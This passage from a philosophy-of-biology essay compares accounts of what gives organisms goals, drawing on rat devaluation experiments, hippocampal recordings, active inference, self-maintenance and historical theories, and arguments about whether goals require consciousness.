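Rats often do combine them. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats put off their food by nausea pressed the lever much less than the others in the unrewarded test. If devaluation had no effect, a difference that large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports a design that separates this effect from a general loss of interest in food or levers. The rats had two levers, each of which had earned a different food, and they ate their fill of one food before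 the test. They then pressed the lever for that food less than the other lever, a difference that would be just as rare if devaluation had no effect.

A goal loop alone would not predict this, because a low f_est should make a rat's behaviour more variable, but these rats changed their behaviour in a specific direction before anything had gone wrong. The two-lever result is good evidence of planning in a minimal sense, since the rats compared two actions by their expected outcomes. It doesn't show that they simulated a series of steps.

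Some rats fail the test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned to press a different lever for each of two signals ate fewer of the devalued sugar pellets but kept pressing for them as much as other rats did. When the levers delivered pellets again, these rats pressed less than the others. Their pressing was a habit that changed only when they experienced its result.

### Brain activity that runs ahead

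A rat at a junction in a maze often stops and looks down one path and then the other. Psychologists call this *vicarious trial and error*. According to *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, the psychologist Edward Tolman found that rats did this more while learning to tell two curtains apart and less once they knew the task well. This is the pattern one would expect if the rats were deliberating.

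Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, suggest what may be happening. Each of its *place cells* usually fires when the animal is in a particular spot, so researchers can estimate a rat's position from which cells are active. Johnson and Redish recorded from groups of these cells while rats ran a maze with several T-junctions. *The hippocampus and exploration* explains that at the junction where a wrong turn had the worst consequences, cells also fired for places where the rat was not. Their firing moved in a coordinated sweep along the possible routes ahead while the rat looked back and forth.

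Pfeiffer and Foster found something similar in an open arena with 36 locations, where rats had learned which one held a reward. *Wandering tales* reports that the rats could return to it from random starting points along routes they had never taken. Before they set off, their place cells fired in sequences that tended to match the route they then took. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* notes that the match was far from perfect. Some rats reached the same end-point by another path, some followed the sequence briefly and then diverged, and in a few cases the rat's path never overlapped with the sequence.

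It is uncertain whether place cell activity that represents possible paths guides a rat's choice between them. Kenneth Kay and colleagues found that place cells can alternate between two possible paths about eight times a second. Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths* reports that the alternation grew stronger as rats approached the decision point but did not seem to control which path they chose. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, sequences reached further ahead as rats learned where the reward was, on both correct and error trials.

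Planning also requires the animal to evaluate what it predicts. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* describes a proposal that a rat's place cells predict where each path leads and that its ventral striatum, which responds to rewards and their cues, evaluates the outcome based on the rat's current needs. This would fit the devaluation results well, but researchers know little about how the brain links an expected outcome to a particular action.

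It is also unclear whether place cells represent the goal itself. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* tested six rats on a maze where two of the four routes led to the same place. The cells fired differently on those two routes, so their firing depended on the route rather than the destination. But Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, found that many place cells fire most when a rat is heading towards a particular point. These points cluster near the goal, and they shifted when the experimenters moved the goal. The hippocampus may not be necessary once a goal is familiar, since *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* describes animals that took new routes to a fixed goal without a working hippocampus. The devaluation experiments are therefore stronger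 evidence that rats act on expected outcomes, while the recordings suggest how they might do so.

### Active inference

In the theory of *active inference*, a system's degree of goal-directedness depends on how far ahead its model reaches. The theory starts from surprise, a measure of how improbable a sensation is according to the system's model, calculated as minus the natural logarithm of its probability. A sensation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. According to the theory, organisms keep surprise low either by improving their models or by acting so that they sense what they expect. Because they can't calculate surprise directly, they minimise *free energy*, a quantity that is never less than the surprise.

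Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, use the theory to distinguish a cup of tea from the person drinking it. The cup cools towards room temperature, and a model of its present state is enough to predict this. The drinker adds cold milk because she expects it to stop the tea scalding her. Her model covers the consequences of actions she has not yet taken, which Beni and Friston call temporal depth. They say evolution lacks this depth, because selection acts on how organisms fare now and does not compare possible futures.

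Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, distinguish three grades.

| Behaviour | How the system chooses | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | It corrects present deviations without anticipating what its actions will lead to | Thermostats |
| Sentient | It compares the sensations that its possible actions would lead to | Perhaps insects |
| Intentional | It also rules out actions that would keep it from a particular final state | Perhaps mammals |

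"Sentient" normally means able to feel, but here it means only that a system plans using the expected consequences of its actions. Friston and colleagues leave open whether their approach could also explain experience. Other writers in the field are less careful. *Conscious active inference I*, for example, treats "sentient" and "conscious" as synonyms.

A sentient system in this technical sense chooses an action *u* with a probability proportional to $e^{-G(u)}$. *G* is the *expected free energy*, which is the expected cost of the action minus the information the system expects to gain from it. Suppose a careful sip has an expected cost of 0.2 and an expected information gain of 0.5 for the tea drinker, so its *G* is −0.3. Pouring the tea away has an expected cost and information gain of 0, so its *G* is 0. Choosing between these two actions, she sips with a probability of about 57%. An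 intentional system uses $e^{-G(u)-H(u)}$, where *H* is a penalty for actions that rule out the intended state. If she intends to finish the tea and pouring it away has a penalty of 5, the probability that she sips rises to 99.5%.

Friston and colleagues find which actions to penalise by working backwards from the intended state. They identify every state from which the system could reach the intended one in a single step, then every state from which it could reach those, and so on until they reach the present state. The system then avoids any next step that is not on one of these paths to the intended state.

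One test compared two agents on a puzzle that involves moving four balls between three towers until they match a target arrangement. The first agent only preferred outcomes that looked like the target. The second also treated the target as an intended state and worked backwards from it. Each had 12 moves for each of 100 problems. The first agent failed whenever the solution needed five or more moves, because it could not detect that a move away from the target would help. The second solved every problem, including some that needed eight moves or more. Both evaluated only their next move, so the difference in performance came entirely from working backwards.

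Friston and colleagues also simulated a 2022 experiment in which neurons in a dish learned to play the video game Pong. Nobody knew how to reward the neurons, so the experimenters gave them unpredictable noise whenever they missed the ball. A simulated agent without intended states learned to avoid the noise and managed rallies of up to seven hits, but at most four when the box was wider and lower. An agent with hitting the ball as an intended state played this harder version fluently after about three minutes of simulated time. Because the living neurons never played that well, Friston and colleagues suggest that the neurons' behaviour was sentient but not intentional.

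The simulations show that working backwards from an end-point makes an agent much better at reaching it. They give weaker support for classifying animals into the three grades, because a rat that passes a devaluation test with one lever and fails with another would belong to different grades depending on the lever.

### Does a goal have to be represented?

Some philosophers and scientists think that a system has a goal only if it represents a future state and acts to bring it about. This view would deny that a bacterium has any goal. Beni and Friston say that when a system models the consequences of its actions, its goals become intended states that may or may not come about, so people can have goals but the weather cannot. They do not dismiss simpler forms of goal-directedness as fake.

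The cat at the empty mousehole supports the stricter view. A representation of catching a mouse would explain why the cat is waiting for a mouse and not for cream, whereas a low food component in its f_est would only make food its goal.

Representing an outcome can also settle which goal an animal has when its behaviour fits more than one. The plankton, for example, might be seeking either light or safety. If they could learn that a certain light level no longer meant safety, and changed course before coming to harm, it would be reasonable to say they were seeking safety. This is a form of the devaluation test, which most simple organisms would probably fail.

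Still, requiring planning for any goal at all seems too strict. Friston and colleagues accept that by their definition a baby cannot act intentionally, because it lacks a precise model of the hidden states of its world. Yet a hungry baby searching for the breast is surely after milk. The rats with a pressing habit are a less obvious case, but they did press less once the unpleasant pellets arrived. So something in them registered the result and corrected the habit, though later than a planner would have.

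Requiring a represented goal also creates a practical difficulty, because researchers have to decide which internal states count as one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that attempts to find goals inside a system run into problems of this kind. In the place-cell recordings, for example, the same region seems to represent the route in one maze and the goal in another.

An agent can also plan very well towards a goal that is not its own. The internal model predicts what will happen, but it does not determine which outcome is better. The antelope that planned its way to the river used the same daily values as the antelope that stayed at the pool, and those values had to come from outside the model, such as from the animal's need for water. In the tower puzzle, the researchers supplied the target arrangement, and the agent, like the thermostat, would have worked just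 as hard towards any other target.

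## Could something other than a fitness estimate ground goals?

In van Hateren's theory, fitness is the standard that makes one outcome better than another for an organism. Several other accounts of goals also do without consciousness but base the standard on something else, such as the organism's ancestry, its need to keep rebuilding itself, its habits or its surroundings.

### What natural selection favoured

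In the historical account developed by the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, a trait is for whatever effect led natural selection to favour earlier versions of it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, while the sound made no difference, so hearts are for pumping. Past pumping also explains why today's antelopes have hearts.

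This account handles failure better than persistence and plasticity did. A malformed heart that has never pumped properly is still for pumping, because it descends from hearts that did. The same reasoning applies to behaviour. Hill and colleagues describe Neander's use of experiments in which toads approached dummy shapes, such as a rectangle moving lengthwise, like a worm. The response spread because it helped the toads' ancestors catch prey, so a toad that approaches a rectangle is after prey and has made a mistake.

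The historical account has trouble with an organism that has no ancestors. Suppose some molecules in a swamp happen to form an exact copy of a living antelope. (Philosophers call the human version Swampman.) The copy runs from lions and walks to the waterhole, but on the historical account its heart has no function and it doesn't have the goal of getting water.

Van Hateren thinks such cases show that history cannot give an organism a goal that helps to cause what it does, because the next state of a physical process depends only on its present state, however it got there. Millikan appealed to the unbroken chain of reproduction between an organism and its ancestors, but reproduction is also a physical process that passes on only its latest state. Van Hateren also objects to treating DNA as a memory of the past, because calling it a memory already assumes that it has a function, which the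 theory is supposed to explain.

Millikan and Neander can accept the verdict about the copy. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, even if no test of the paper could reveal it, because being genuine depends on where the note came from. This is a fair defence of a theory about what traits are for, but it works less well for a theory of what the antelope is pursuing now, since the antelope and its copy would do the same things from the same immediate causes. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, describe history as a distant explanation of goal-directedness and information now present in the organism as the immediate one.

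Van Hateren's theory gives history a smaller role. Selection built the fitness estimate, but once the estimate exists, its present structure determines the organism's goals. The swamp antelope's thirst would therefore be about water from its first moment. *Constructing a Naturalistic Theory of Intentionality* (van Hateren, 2020) accordingly distinguishes this account of aboutness from earlier evolutionary ones.

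### Having to rebuild oneself

A rock can last a million years without doing anything, but an antelope would die if its internal processes stopped, because its parts constantly break down. Some philosophers, including Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, ground goals in this need for self-maintenance.

Their account relies on *constraints*, structures that channel a process or make it possible and stay unchanged while it happens. A pipe channels water, and an enzyme makes a reaction possible. Unlike the water in a pipe, the reactions in a cell build the structures that constrain them. Suppose enzyme A helps to make enzyme B, B helps to make C, and C helps to make A. If each loses 10% of its molecules an hour and C stops working, more than half of A will be gone after seven hours, and B will decline in turn. Each enzyme exists only because the others keep working. This circular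 dependence is called *closure of constraints*.

*What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2017) argues that an organisation of this kind has a goal because the effects of its activity help determine whether it continues to exist. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* connects this approach to Immanuel Kant's notion of a natural purpose, which is, roughly, something whose parts and whole exist for each other.

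On this account, a goal belongs to the system whose continued existence depends on pursuing it. A bacterium that stopped taking in food would eventually fall apart, whereas a thermostat exists whether or not the room is warm. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, also uses the account to distinguish goals from mere direction. A marble ends up at the bottom of a bowl, but being there doesn't keep it in existence. The account implies that the swamp antelope has goals as soon as it exists, since its parts already depend on one another.

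Bich reports the further argument that the historical account seems to presuppose the goals it sets out to explain, because natural selection needs organisms that already keep themselves alive and reproduce. This follows only if anything that keeps itself going has a goal. A candle flame keeps itself burning, since its heat melts the wax and draws in fresh air, but it doesn't seem to have a goal. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) raises a similar objection about autocatalysis, in which the product of a chemical reaction speeds up that reaction.

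Mossio and Bich reply that a circular process qualifies only if it produces constraints that depend on one another, and a flame doesn't make its own wick. They concede that simpler self-organising systems remain controversial. In a newer, more demanding version of the account, Bich holds that making and replacing parts is too narrow a basis for goals, because organisms also control their own processes to suit the circumstances. *E. coli*, for example, can start making the enzymes it needs to digest lactose when it runs out of glucose, but a flame has no mechanism for detecting a shortage of wax and burning differently in response.

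This revision brings the account much closer to van Hateren's, because anything that regulates a cell has to register something about how the cell is doing, and is therefore a limited estimate of the cell's success. But a cell could have many separate regulators without an overall estimate, and its regulators needn't use randomness.

The two accounts still disagree about reproduction. Pacific salmon stop eating on the way to their spawning grounds, then spawn and die. The journey is a success judged by fitness but a failure judged by self-maintenance. Defenders of self-maintenance could say that spawning maintains the salmon's organisation in the next generation. But then the lineage is maintaining itself, which makes it harder to attribute the goal to the individual fish.

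### Self-sustaining habits

Barandiaran and Rama extend self-maintenance from the body to behaviour. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. In their view, a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but an animal's habits depend on one another. The most general goal of the animal's behaviour is to keep this web of habits from falling apart, and more specific goals contribute to that one.

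They describe goals as attractors but recognise that this description is incomplete. If a goal were just the state in which a system ends up, no one could fail to reach a goal, and the goal of every living thing would be death. A goal also stops attracting an animal once the animal reaches it. They therefore picture behaviour as a ball rolling on an elastic sheet, whose movement changes the slopes ahead of it.

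Their minimal requirements cover a whole action from start to finish.

| Stage | What the agent must do or be able to do | A shopper who wants bread |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Start the behaviour in relation to the goal | She goes out for bread. If she finds a €50 note on the way, that was not a goal of her walk. |
| Execution: compensation | Correct for disturbances | She keeps her balance in a strong wind. |
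| Execution: alternatives | Change strategy when something is in the way | She takes another street when the road is closed. |
| Termination: success | Register that the goal is satisfied and move on to another | She buys the bread and goes home to make dinner. |
| Termination: failure, then persistence | Repeat the attempt where repeating makes sense, adjust it, or substitute another strategy | She knocks again at the bakery, knocks harder, or tries the supermarket. |
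| Termination: failure, then abandonment | Give up this goal for another that fits her wider goals | She buys rice. |

Barandiaran and Rama require the agent to be capable of all of these, though no single action will display them all. Halting after a failure doesn't count, and neither does blind repetition, which rules out a thermostat that keeps signalling to a broken heater. These requirements are considerably stricter than Nagel's persistence and plasticity, which cover only the execution stage.

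Barandiaran and Rama apply these requirements to a mistake that infants make at around 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. Infants meet many of the requirements even when they make this mistake. They change direction if the box at A moves while they are on their way to it, and they look more at the people around them when they fail to find the toy. Barandiaran and Rama attribute the error to a lack of coordination, because the infant looks towards B but reaches for A out of habit. Their explanation is supported by the finding that infants do better if they stand for the search at B after sitting for the earlier ones, which presumably weakens the habit.

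However, coordination is not enough to avoid error. If someone secretly moved the toy to a third place, the infant could look and reach towards B in perfect coordination and still be wrong. Barandiaran and Rama can say that the infant still wants the toy, so its search is unfinished. This is plausible, but it makes the mistake a failure to get what the infant wanted, and they then have to explain why the infant wanted the toy.

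The account has an advantage in explaining goals that have little to do with survival. Barandiaran and Rama mention a musician who trains for years to play in a famous concert hall that no longer exists. That ambition can organise much of the musician's life whether or not it raises anyone's fitness. The same reasoning seems to make a smoker's next cigarette a genuine goal, since smoking is a self-sustaining habit that can become part of many others. This description of smokers seems right to me, though it means that someone's own goal can be bad for them.

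### Mistakes and markers

Hill and colleagues start with the ways an activity can go wrong. An action can come too early or too late, be too weak or too strong, or have the wrong target. They want to describe goal-directedness before explaining it, so they leave open whether a goal-directed system has to *have* a goal.

Hill and colleagues give blood clotting as one example. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, have no receptors for injury. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that blood reliably meets when a vessel is damaged. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a *marker*, meaning something that differs from what matters but occurs with it regularly enough for the organism to use. Animals also rely on markers, such as a stretched stomach, to stop eating in time. Nutrients can take hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that ate until they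 arrived would eat far too much.

Relying on markers makes mistakes possible. The same amino acids on a fatty plaque can start a clot that blocks an artery, even though there is no wound. We can't tell from the chemistry alone which responses are mistakes. A very different molecule could work just as well as a marker if it reliably accompanied injury, while a slightly altered one could fatally delay clotting.

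A mistake also needs a standard, and Hill and colleagues use survival as the standard for clotting. They treat it as uncontroversial that organisms have survival goals, which is reasonable for physiology but leaves open what makes survival a goal. Their account is therefore compatible with the historical account, self-maintenance or a fitness estimate. They also discuss young zebra finches, which learn to sing by imitating their fathers. Certain neurons in a young finch become more active when its song is closer to its father's. Their activity is an estimate of success by a standard other than fitness, although the ability to use that standard presumably evolved because singing well helps males reproduce.

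### Direction from outside

All these accounts put the source of goals in the organism or its ancestors. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) instead argue that a goal-directed thing is directed from outside, by a larger *field* in which it moves. A field is any physical structure that surrounds the thing and acts on it in a consistent way. For example, a sea turtle finds the beach where it hatched by following the Earth's magnetic field. The field can put the turtle back on course however far a current carries it, which explains both persistence and plasticity. The turtle's brain is necessary, but on this view only the field directs the turtle.

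A dung beetle, for example, rolls its ball of dung straight away from the pile so that other beetles can't steal it, and it steers by the Milky Way. When researchers put small shields on beetles' heads to block the sky, the beetles lost their way. An explanation of how the beetle steers therefore has to include the sky as well as the beetle's nerves and muscles.

But a field doesn't determine what the goal is. In the same sugar gradient, one bacterium could swim towards the sugar and another away from it. The same field surrounds both, so the difference must lie in the bacteria. Hill and colleagues make this objection using the worm *C. elegans*. Some harmful bacteria smell like food to it, and it approaches them. After a bad experience, some worms learn to avoid the smell, even though the bacteria and their smell have not changed. Levin's experiments on regenerating flatworms helped to inspire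 field theory, yet Levin and Resnik also think that fields are insufficient without cells that interpret them.

Babcock and McShea could reply that a field only has to be outside the part it directs. Hormones can form a field for a tissue, and even wants and intentions count as fields. The worm's altered nervous system could then be the field that directs its muscles. This saves the theory, but it moves the explanation of the worm's goal inside the worm. A fitness estimate spread throughout an organism might also count as a field for its parts, though it would control how much they vary and not where they go.

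Another problem with field theory is that it counts a marble in a bowl as goal-directed to a minimal degree. Babcock and McShea accept this, and elsewhere they challenge the usual sharp divisions between systems that can seek or prefer things and systems that can't. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) criticises field theory and describes it as modelling living things on artefacts. Field theory explains well how things stay on course, but a torpedo also stays on course, and the theory gives no reason to say that the target is the torpedo's own goal.

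### Are these goals only apparent?

Van Hateren argues that goals grounded in history or self-maintenance would be only apparent because, like the structure of the weather, they would be objective but have no causal power of their own. One could simulate a cell from its molecules and their local interactions without mentioning its organisation, just as one could simulate the atmosphere without mentioning storms.

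The charge has some force against the historical account, since the antelope and its swamp copy would do the same things whatever their histories. It is much weaker against self-maintenance. Bourrat and Barron compare an organism, which maintains itself, with a soup of the same lipids, proteins and other molecules, which doesn't. Rearranging the same molecules changes what happens next. Van Hateren uses this kind of test to show that the match between f_est and *f* is a cause. He can reply that the positions and interactions of the molecules already explain the difference, but someone could say the same about the match. If the match makes a goal genuine without adding anything to the physics, organisation can too.

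Van Hateren's theory is better distinguished by its claim about what the organism registers. Closure alone is enough for a bacterium to need food, but a system could need something without registering whether it had it. An internal estimate connects the need to the behaviour. Bich's regulatory control also makes this connection, so the remaining question is whether the estimate has to be of fitness.

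### Which things could have goals?

Bourrat and Barron propose a rough test for picking out candidates for having goals. The test is whether something can maintain itself and reproduce when it is moved to another point in its normal environment. If it can do so only in a particular position within a larger system, any goal probably belongs to the larger system.

A human gene fails this test because, if moved to a random place in the nucleus, it generally won't get copied. Copying has to begin at special stretches of DNA that the gene lacks. Outside the nucleus, nothing would repair the gene, and the cell might destroy it as foreign. A heart also fails, because a surgeon would have to reconnect it. Many cells pass, including bacteria, which can live almost anywhere in their usual watery surroundings. Many human cells can survive for a while if moved within the body, though a long motor neuron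 can't. Most whole organisms pass easily, and so do honeybee colonies, which beekeepers routinely move.

The results depend on the choice of environment. A chromosome passes if we treat the nucleus as its environment and fails if we treat the whole cell as its environment. Some retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves to other places in the genome, pass because they carry the instructions for the proteins they need. They have no fitness estimate, and few people would say that they want anything. Bourrat and Barron claim only that whatever passes is a candidate, so the test can exclude a gene or a heart but can't establish that a cell has goals.

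### Four hard cases

The accounts differ on the swamp antelope, a sterile mule, a candle flame, and a bacterium that swims towards a new poison because the poison fits its sugar receptors. Van Hateren states his conclusions about the antelope, the mule and the flame, and most of the other conclusions follow from the definitions.

| Account | Duplicate with no history | Sterile mule | Bacterium drawn to poison | Candle flame |
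|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness estimate | Same goals as the original | Usual goals | After food, with a wrong estimate | No goal |
| Historical | No goals | Usual goals | After food, by mistake | No goal |
| Self-maintenance | Same goals as the original | Goals that help it stay alive | After its own survival, and failing | No goal, if closure or regulation is necessary |
| Sensorimotor | Same goals as the original | Usual goals | No sensorimotor goal, as it has no nervous system | No goal |
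| Mistake-based | Same goals as the original | Usual goals | After food, misled by a marker | No goal, as it can't make mistakes |
| Field | Same goals as the original | Usual goals | Heading for the poison | At most a minimal goal |

Bourrat and Barron restrict their test to biology, so it doesn't cover the flame. If it did, the result would depend on whether the wick and wax count as part of the flame's environment. A lit candle carried into the next room keeps burning and can light other candles, but a flame without its wick and wax goes out at once.

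Field theory has the most trouble with the poisoned bacterium, because the bacterium heads for the poison as persistently as it ever headed for sugar. If the goal is wherever the field leads, the bacterium is succeeding. On the self-maintenance account, swimming still has a function even when it takes the bacterium towards poison and contributes nothing to survival, because the rest of the cell depends on swimming to bring in sugar. Barandiaran and Rama use this kind of dependence to explain why a heart is for pumping, and it also explains why the bacterium's swimming has gone wrong.

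Van Hateren's position on the bacterium is less clear than the table suggests, because he says a high f_est works as a goal whatever it represents. If so, the bacterium achieves its goal until it dies, whereas the table treats it as making a mistake, like the insect that lays its eggs on a car bonnet.

The mule is a harder case for van Hateren than he allows. He says that mules have a normal estimating process and therefore the usual functions. But he measures fitness by expected offspring, so an accurate estimate for a sterile mule would be zero throughout its life. With that estimate, the typical change in its behaviour under the rule in his simulations would be 9, compared with about 0.5 for a thriving animal, so a mule behaves sensibly only because its estimate is badly wrong.

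The match between f_est and *f* also cannot raise the mule's later fitness, which stays at zero whatever the mule does. Sterile worker ants are different because they help relatives to reproduce, and van Hateren has extended his definition of fitness to include such help. A mule usually has no relatives to help. Van Hateren could say that the mule's estimate is correct or incorrect by the standards of the horses and donkeys the mule descends from, but that would bring back the history he wanted to leave out.

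The natural solution is to judge the mule's estimate by how well it tracks the mule's prospects of survival. A mule's thirst is accurate if the mule is short of water, and acting on it helps the mule stay alive. Self-maintenance explains this easily, but it doesn't explain as easily why male mules try to mate, since mating helps neither the mule nor any offspring. The historical account explains that most simply. But for most of what a mule does, an estimate of how well it is staying alive would be enough to give it goals of its own.

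## Does having a goal require consciousness?

A mule that is short of water presumably feels thirsty. On the accounts so far, its goal depends on an estimate, on its ancestry or on its need to rebuild itself, but not on that feeling. Many philosophers and some psychologists think the feeling is what makes water a goal for the mule.

### Does aboutness come from experience?

An antelope's goal of drinking is about water. Defenders of *phenomenal intentionality* think that this kind of aboutness comes from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes a strong version, on which only experiences are about anything, from the moderate version that most defenders hold. On the moderate version, other states can also be about things, but at least part of their aboutness must come from experiences. On either version, if a bacterium has no experiences,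 its f_est is not by itself about sugar or fitness.

Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, notes that we always represent a thing in some particular way. Someone can want to meet Superman without wanting to meet Clark Kent, although they are the same man. Searle calls this *aspectual shape* and argues that only consciousness can determine it. He concludes that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious, and he calls this the Connection Principle.

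On this view, we should explain a bacterium's behaviour the way biologists now explain why a plant turns towards the sun. A hormone makes one side of the stem grow faster, and plants that turned this way survived better. This explanation includes a mechanism and a function, but doesn't assume, as people once did, that the plant wants light.

Other defenders treat unconscious states differently. A sleeping shopper may believe that the bakery closes at six. For Searle, her belief is about the bakery because it could lead to a conscious thought about it. Galen Strawson denies that stored beliefs are about anything. Uriah Kriegel says that an unconscious state is about whatever an ideally rational interpreter would take it to be about, and that it gets this content from the interpreter's experiences. On Kriegel's view, a bacterium's estimate might be about sugar, but the bacterium's goal would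 be only apparent because it would depend on an interpreter.

Aspectual shape doesn't obviously require experience. Suppose an antelope has learned to fear the smell of lions but not their roar. Its f_est then drops when it smells a lion, but not when it hears the same lion roar. The estimate depends on how the antelope detects the lion, and we can describe this without deciding whether the antelope feels anything. Searle could reply that an aspect is a way things *seem* to someone, and that nothing need seem any way to this antelope. But that makes consciousness part of what "aspect" means, so the argument becomes circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar objection to Robert Van Gulick.

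It is also unclear what "in principle" allows. Searle accepts that people could have an unconscious desire for water even if a blockage kept it from ever becoming conscious. If a permanent blockage makes no difference, he needs some other reason to exclude the bacterium. Fodor and Lepore complain in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that his only real argument is that he can't think of anything but potential consciousness that would distinguish real aboutness from the fake kind. Prata (2020) objects that some unconscious states already affect behaviour through what they are about. If unnoticed thirst leads a shopper to the drinks aisle, it has to be about drink at that moment, whatever conscious thoughts it might produce later.

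An argument from determinacy is harder to answer. Nothing in our nerves or behaviour seems to settle whether a thought is about rabbits or about undetached rabbit parts, since the two always occur together. We do think about rabbits, so defenders conclude that experience must settle it. Without experience, an animal's goals would be indeterminate too, as the plankton's goal was between light and safety. But this suggests that simple organisms have vague goals, not that they have none. A cat can be trying to catch a mouse even if nothing in the cat distinguishes a mouse from undetached mouse parts. Defenders must also accept that if all the physical facts together leave our thoughts indeterminate and experience doesn't, experience can't be physical.

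Critics often object that too much of the mind is unconscious for experience to be the source of all aboutness. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) rejects the approach outright for this reason. That rejection is too quick, because the moderate version has an account of unconscious states, though a disputed one. Preston Lennon defends a narrower claim, that *thinking* is an experience whose character determines what the thought is about. Even if Lennon is right, the claim need not affect the case of bacteria, because f_est need not be called a thought.

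### Tasting the sugar again

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine reached a similar conclusion from experiments on rats. Outcome-devaluation experiments had shown that rats often press a lever less once the food it delivers has become unpleasant. In a 1991 study, Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats in one session to press a lever for sugar solution, then made them ill with an injection. When the rats next had access to the lever, without any sugar, they pressed it about as much as rats that had become ill too long after the sugar to connect the two. The rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again between the illness and the test.

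Dickinson and Balleine illustrate this with a story about a holiday in Sicily. One of them ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next day he went looking for watermelon as eagerly as before, and it revolted him only when he came across it again.

Hunger works in a similar way. Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for food and then let them get hungry. The hungry rats didn't press more unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. Rats apparently have to learn that a food is worth more when they are hungry, a process Dickinson and Balleine call *incentive learning*.

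They explain it by supposing that a rat has two systems that don't communicate directly. One produces bodily reactions such as hunger and disgust. The other plans, using knowledge of which actions bring which outcomes, but it can't detect that the body now reacts to sugar with disgust. Feeling connects the two. When the rat tastes the sugar again, it feels sick, and the planning system gives sugar a low value. If so, an animal that felt nothing could know how to get sugar but couldn't find out whether sugar was worth getting.

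In a later experiment, rats had learned two actions that led to different outcomes, and both outcomes had become associated with illness. The rats tasted one outcome again after taking an anti-nausea drug and the other without it. Afterwards they preferred the action that led to the outcome they had tasted with the drug. Dickinson and Balleine's theory predicts this, because the rats should have felt less sick when they tasted that outcome.

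The experiments are good evidence that a rat's planning system learns the value of a food through contact with it, but much weaker evidence that the rat has to feel anything. An engineer could build a robot with a table of food values that changed only when food was in its mouth and a signal arrived from its stomach. The robot would keep working for spoiled food until it tasted the food again, and blocking the stomach signal would keep the food's value from falling. The anti-nausea drug presumably reduces the bodily signal as well as any feeling, so it can't show which one the rat needs.

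*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* compares these findings with an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge that seems to conflict with them. Rats that had always had enough salt got a squirt of unpleasantly salty water whenever a metal lever popped out, and they learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that make a rat's body react as though it badly needs salt. The next time the lever appeared, without any salty water, the rats went straight to it and gnawed it, even though they had never tasted salt while they needed it.

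The results may be compatible, because the salt-deprived rats approached a signal, whereas Balleine's rats performed an action to get something. A signal's attraction might change immediately even if an outcome's value doesn't. Still, the salt experiment shows that an animal can be drawn towards something it has only ever disliked, so an animal doesn't always need to have enjoyed something before to pursue it.

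Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge divide reward into "liking", "wanting" and learning, which can occur separately. They put the first two in quotation marks because neither has to be conscious. In one experiment, thirsty people drank more after seeing happy faces flashed too quickly to notice, though they didn't report feeling any better. In another, cocaine users chose a very low dose of the drug over a placebo while reporting that it had no effect. If these results are right, the brain can register something as good without the person noticing any pleasure, and that might be enough for incentive learning.

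### Does anything matter without feeling?

Some people would reach the same conclusion without any experiment. If a system feels nothing, it seems that nothing can matter to it. An outcome might fit the description "the bacterium reaches the sugar", but it would not be a success *for the bacterium*. Kriegel similarly argues that only experience can explain why a mental state is a state *for me*. Kirk Ludwig argues that nothing determines who an unconscious state belongs to unless that state can produce a conscious state in someone. A genuine goal has to belong to the system that pursues it, so if they are right, an unconscious system can't have one.

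The word "matter" can mean that something is good or bad for an organism, or that the organism minds it. A drought matters to a tomato plant only in the first sense. The plant will die without water whether or not it feels anything. A lack of oil is bad for a car only because of what people want from the car, whereas a drought is bad for the plant because the plant maintains itself. That self-maintenance is also enough to establish whose roots are failing to find water, without first finding an experience in the plant.

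Having a goal would require consciousness if experience were part of what makes a system pursue something. Imagine an antelope exactly like an ordinary one in body and behaviour, but with no experiences. It still looks for water whenever its body runs short. If such an antelope is possible, experience isn't needed to explain the search for water. If it is impossible because experience affects behaviour, those who think goals require consciousness should be able to say what an animal without experience would fail to do. Dickinson and Balleine do say this, so their argument is more useful than the general one.

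Experience probably matters a great deal for ethics. Keeping an antelope from water is cruel if the antelope suffers, and it is hard to see how it could be cruel otherwise. People who say that nothing matters to an unfeeling system may be thinking mainly of cruelty, and they can be right about that even if the system has goals.

### Goals first, consciousness later

In van Hateren's theory, all organisms have goals because they all have an internal estimate of their own fitness (f_est). Consciousness came much later, when some animals began to communicate about their estimates.

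Van Hateren divides communication into three kinds. In *instrumental* communication, the response is a reflex. *Meaningful* communication affects what an animal does through its internal fitness estimate (f_est). *Formative* communication changes the form of the f_est, so that different things count towards it. When a mammal bonds with its mother, for example, her presence might come to count for more in its estimate. This is risky because another animal could exploit it, so van Hateren expects it only where two animals have a stable reason to cooperate and nervous systems complex enough to provide safeguards.

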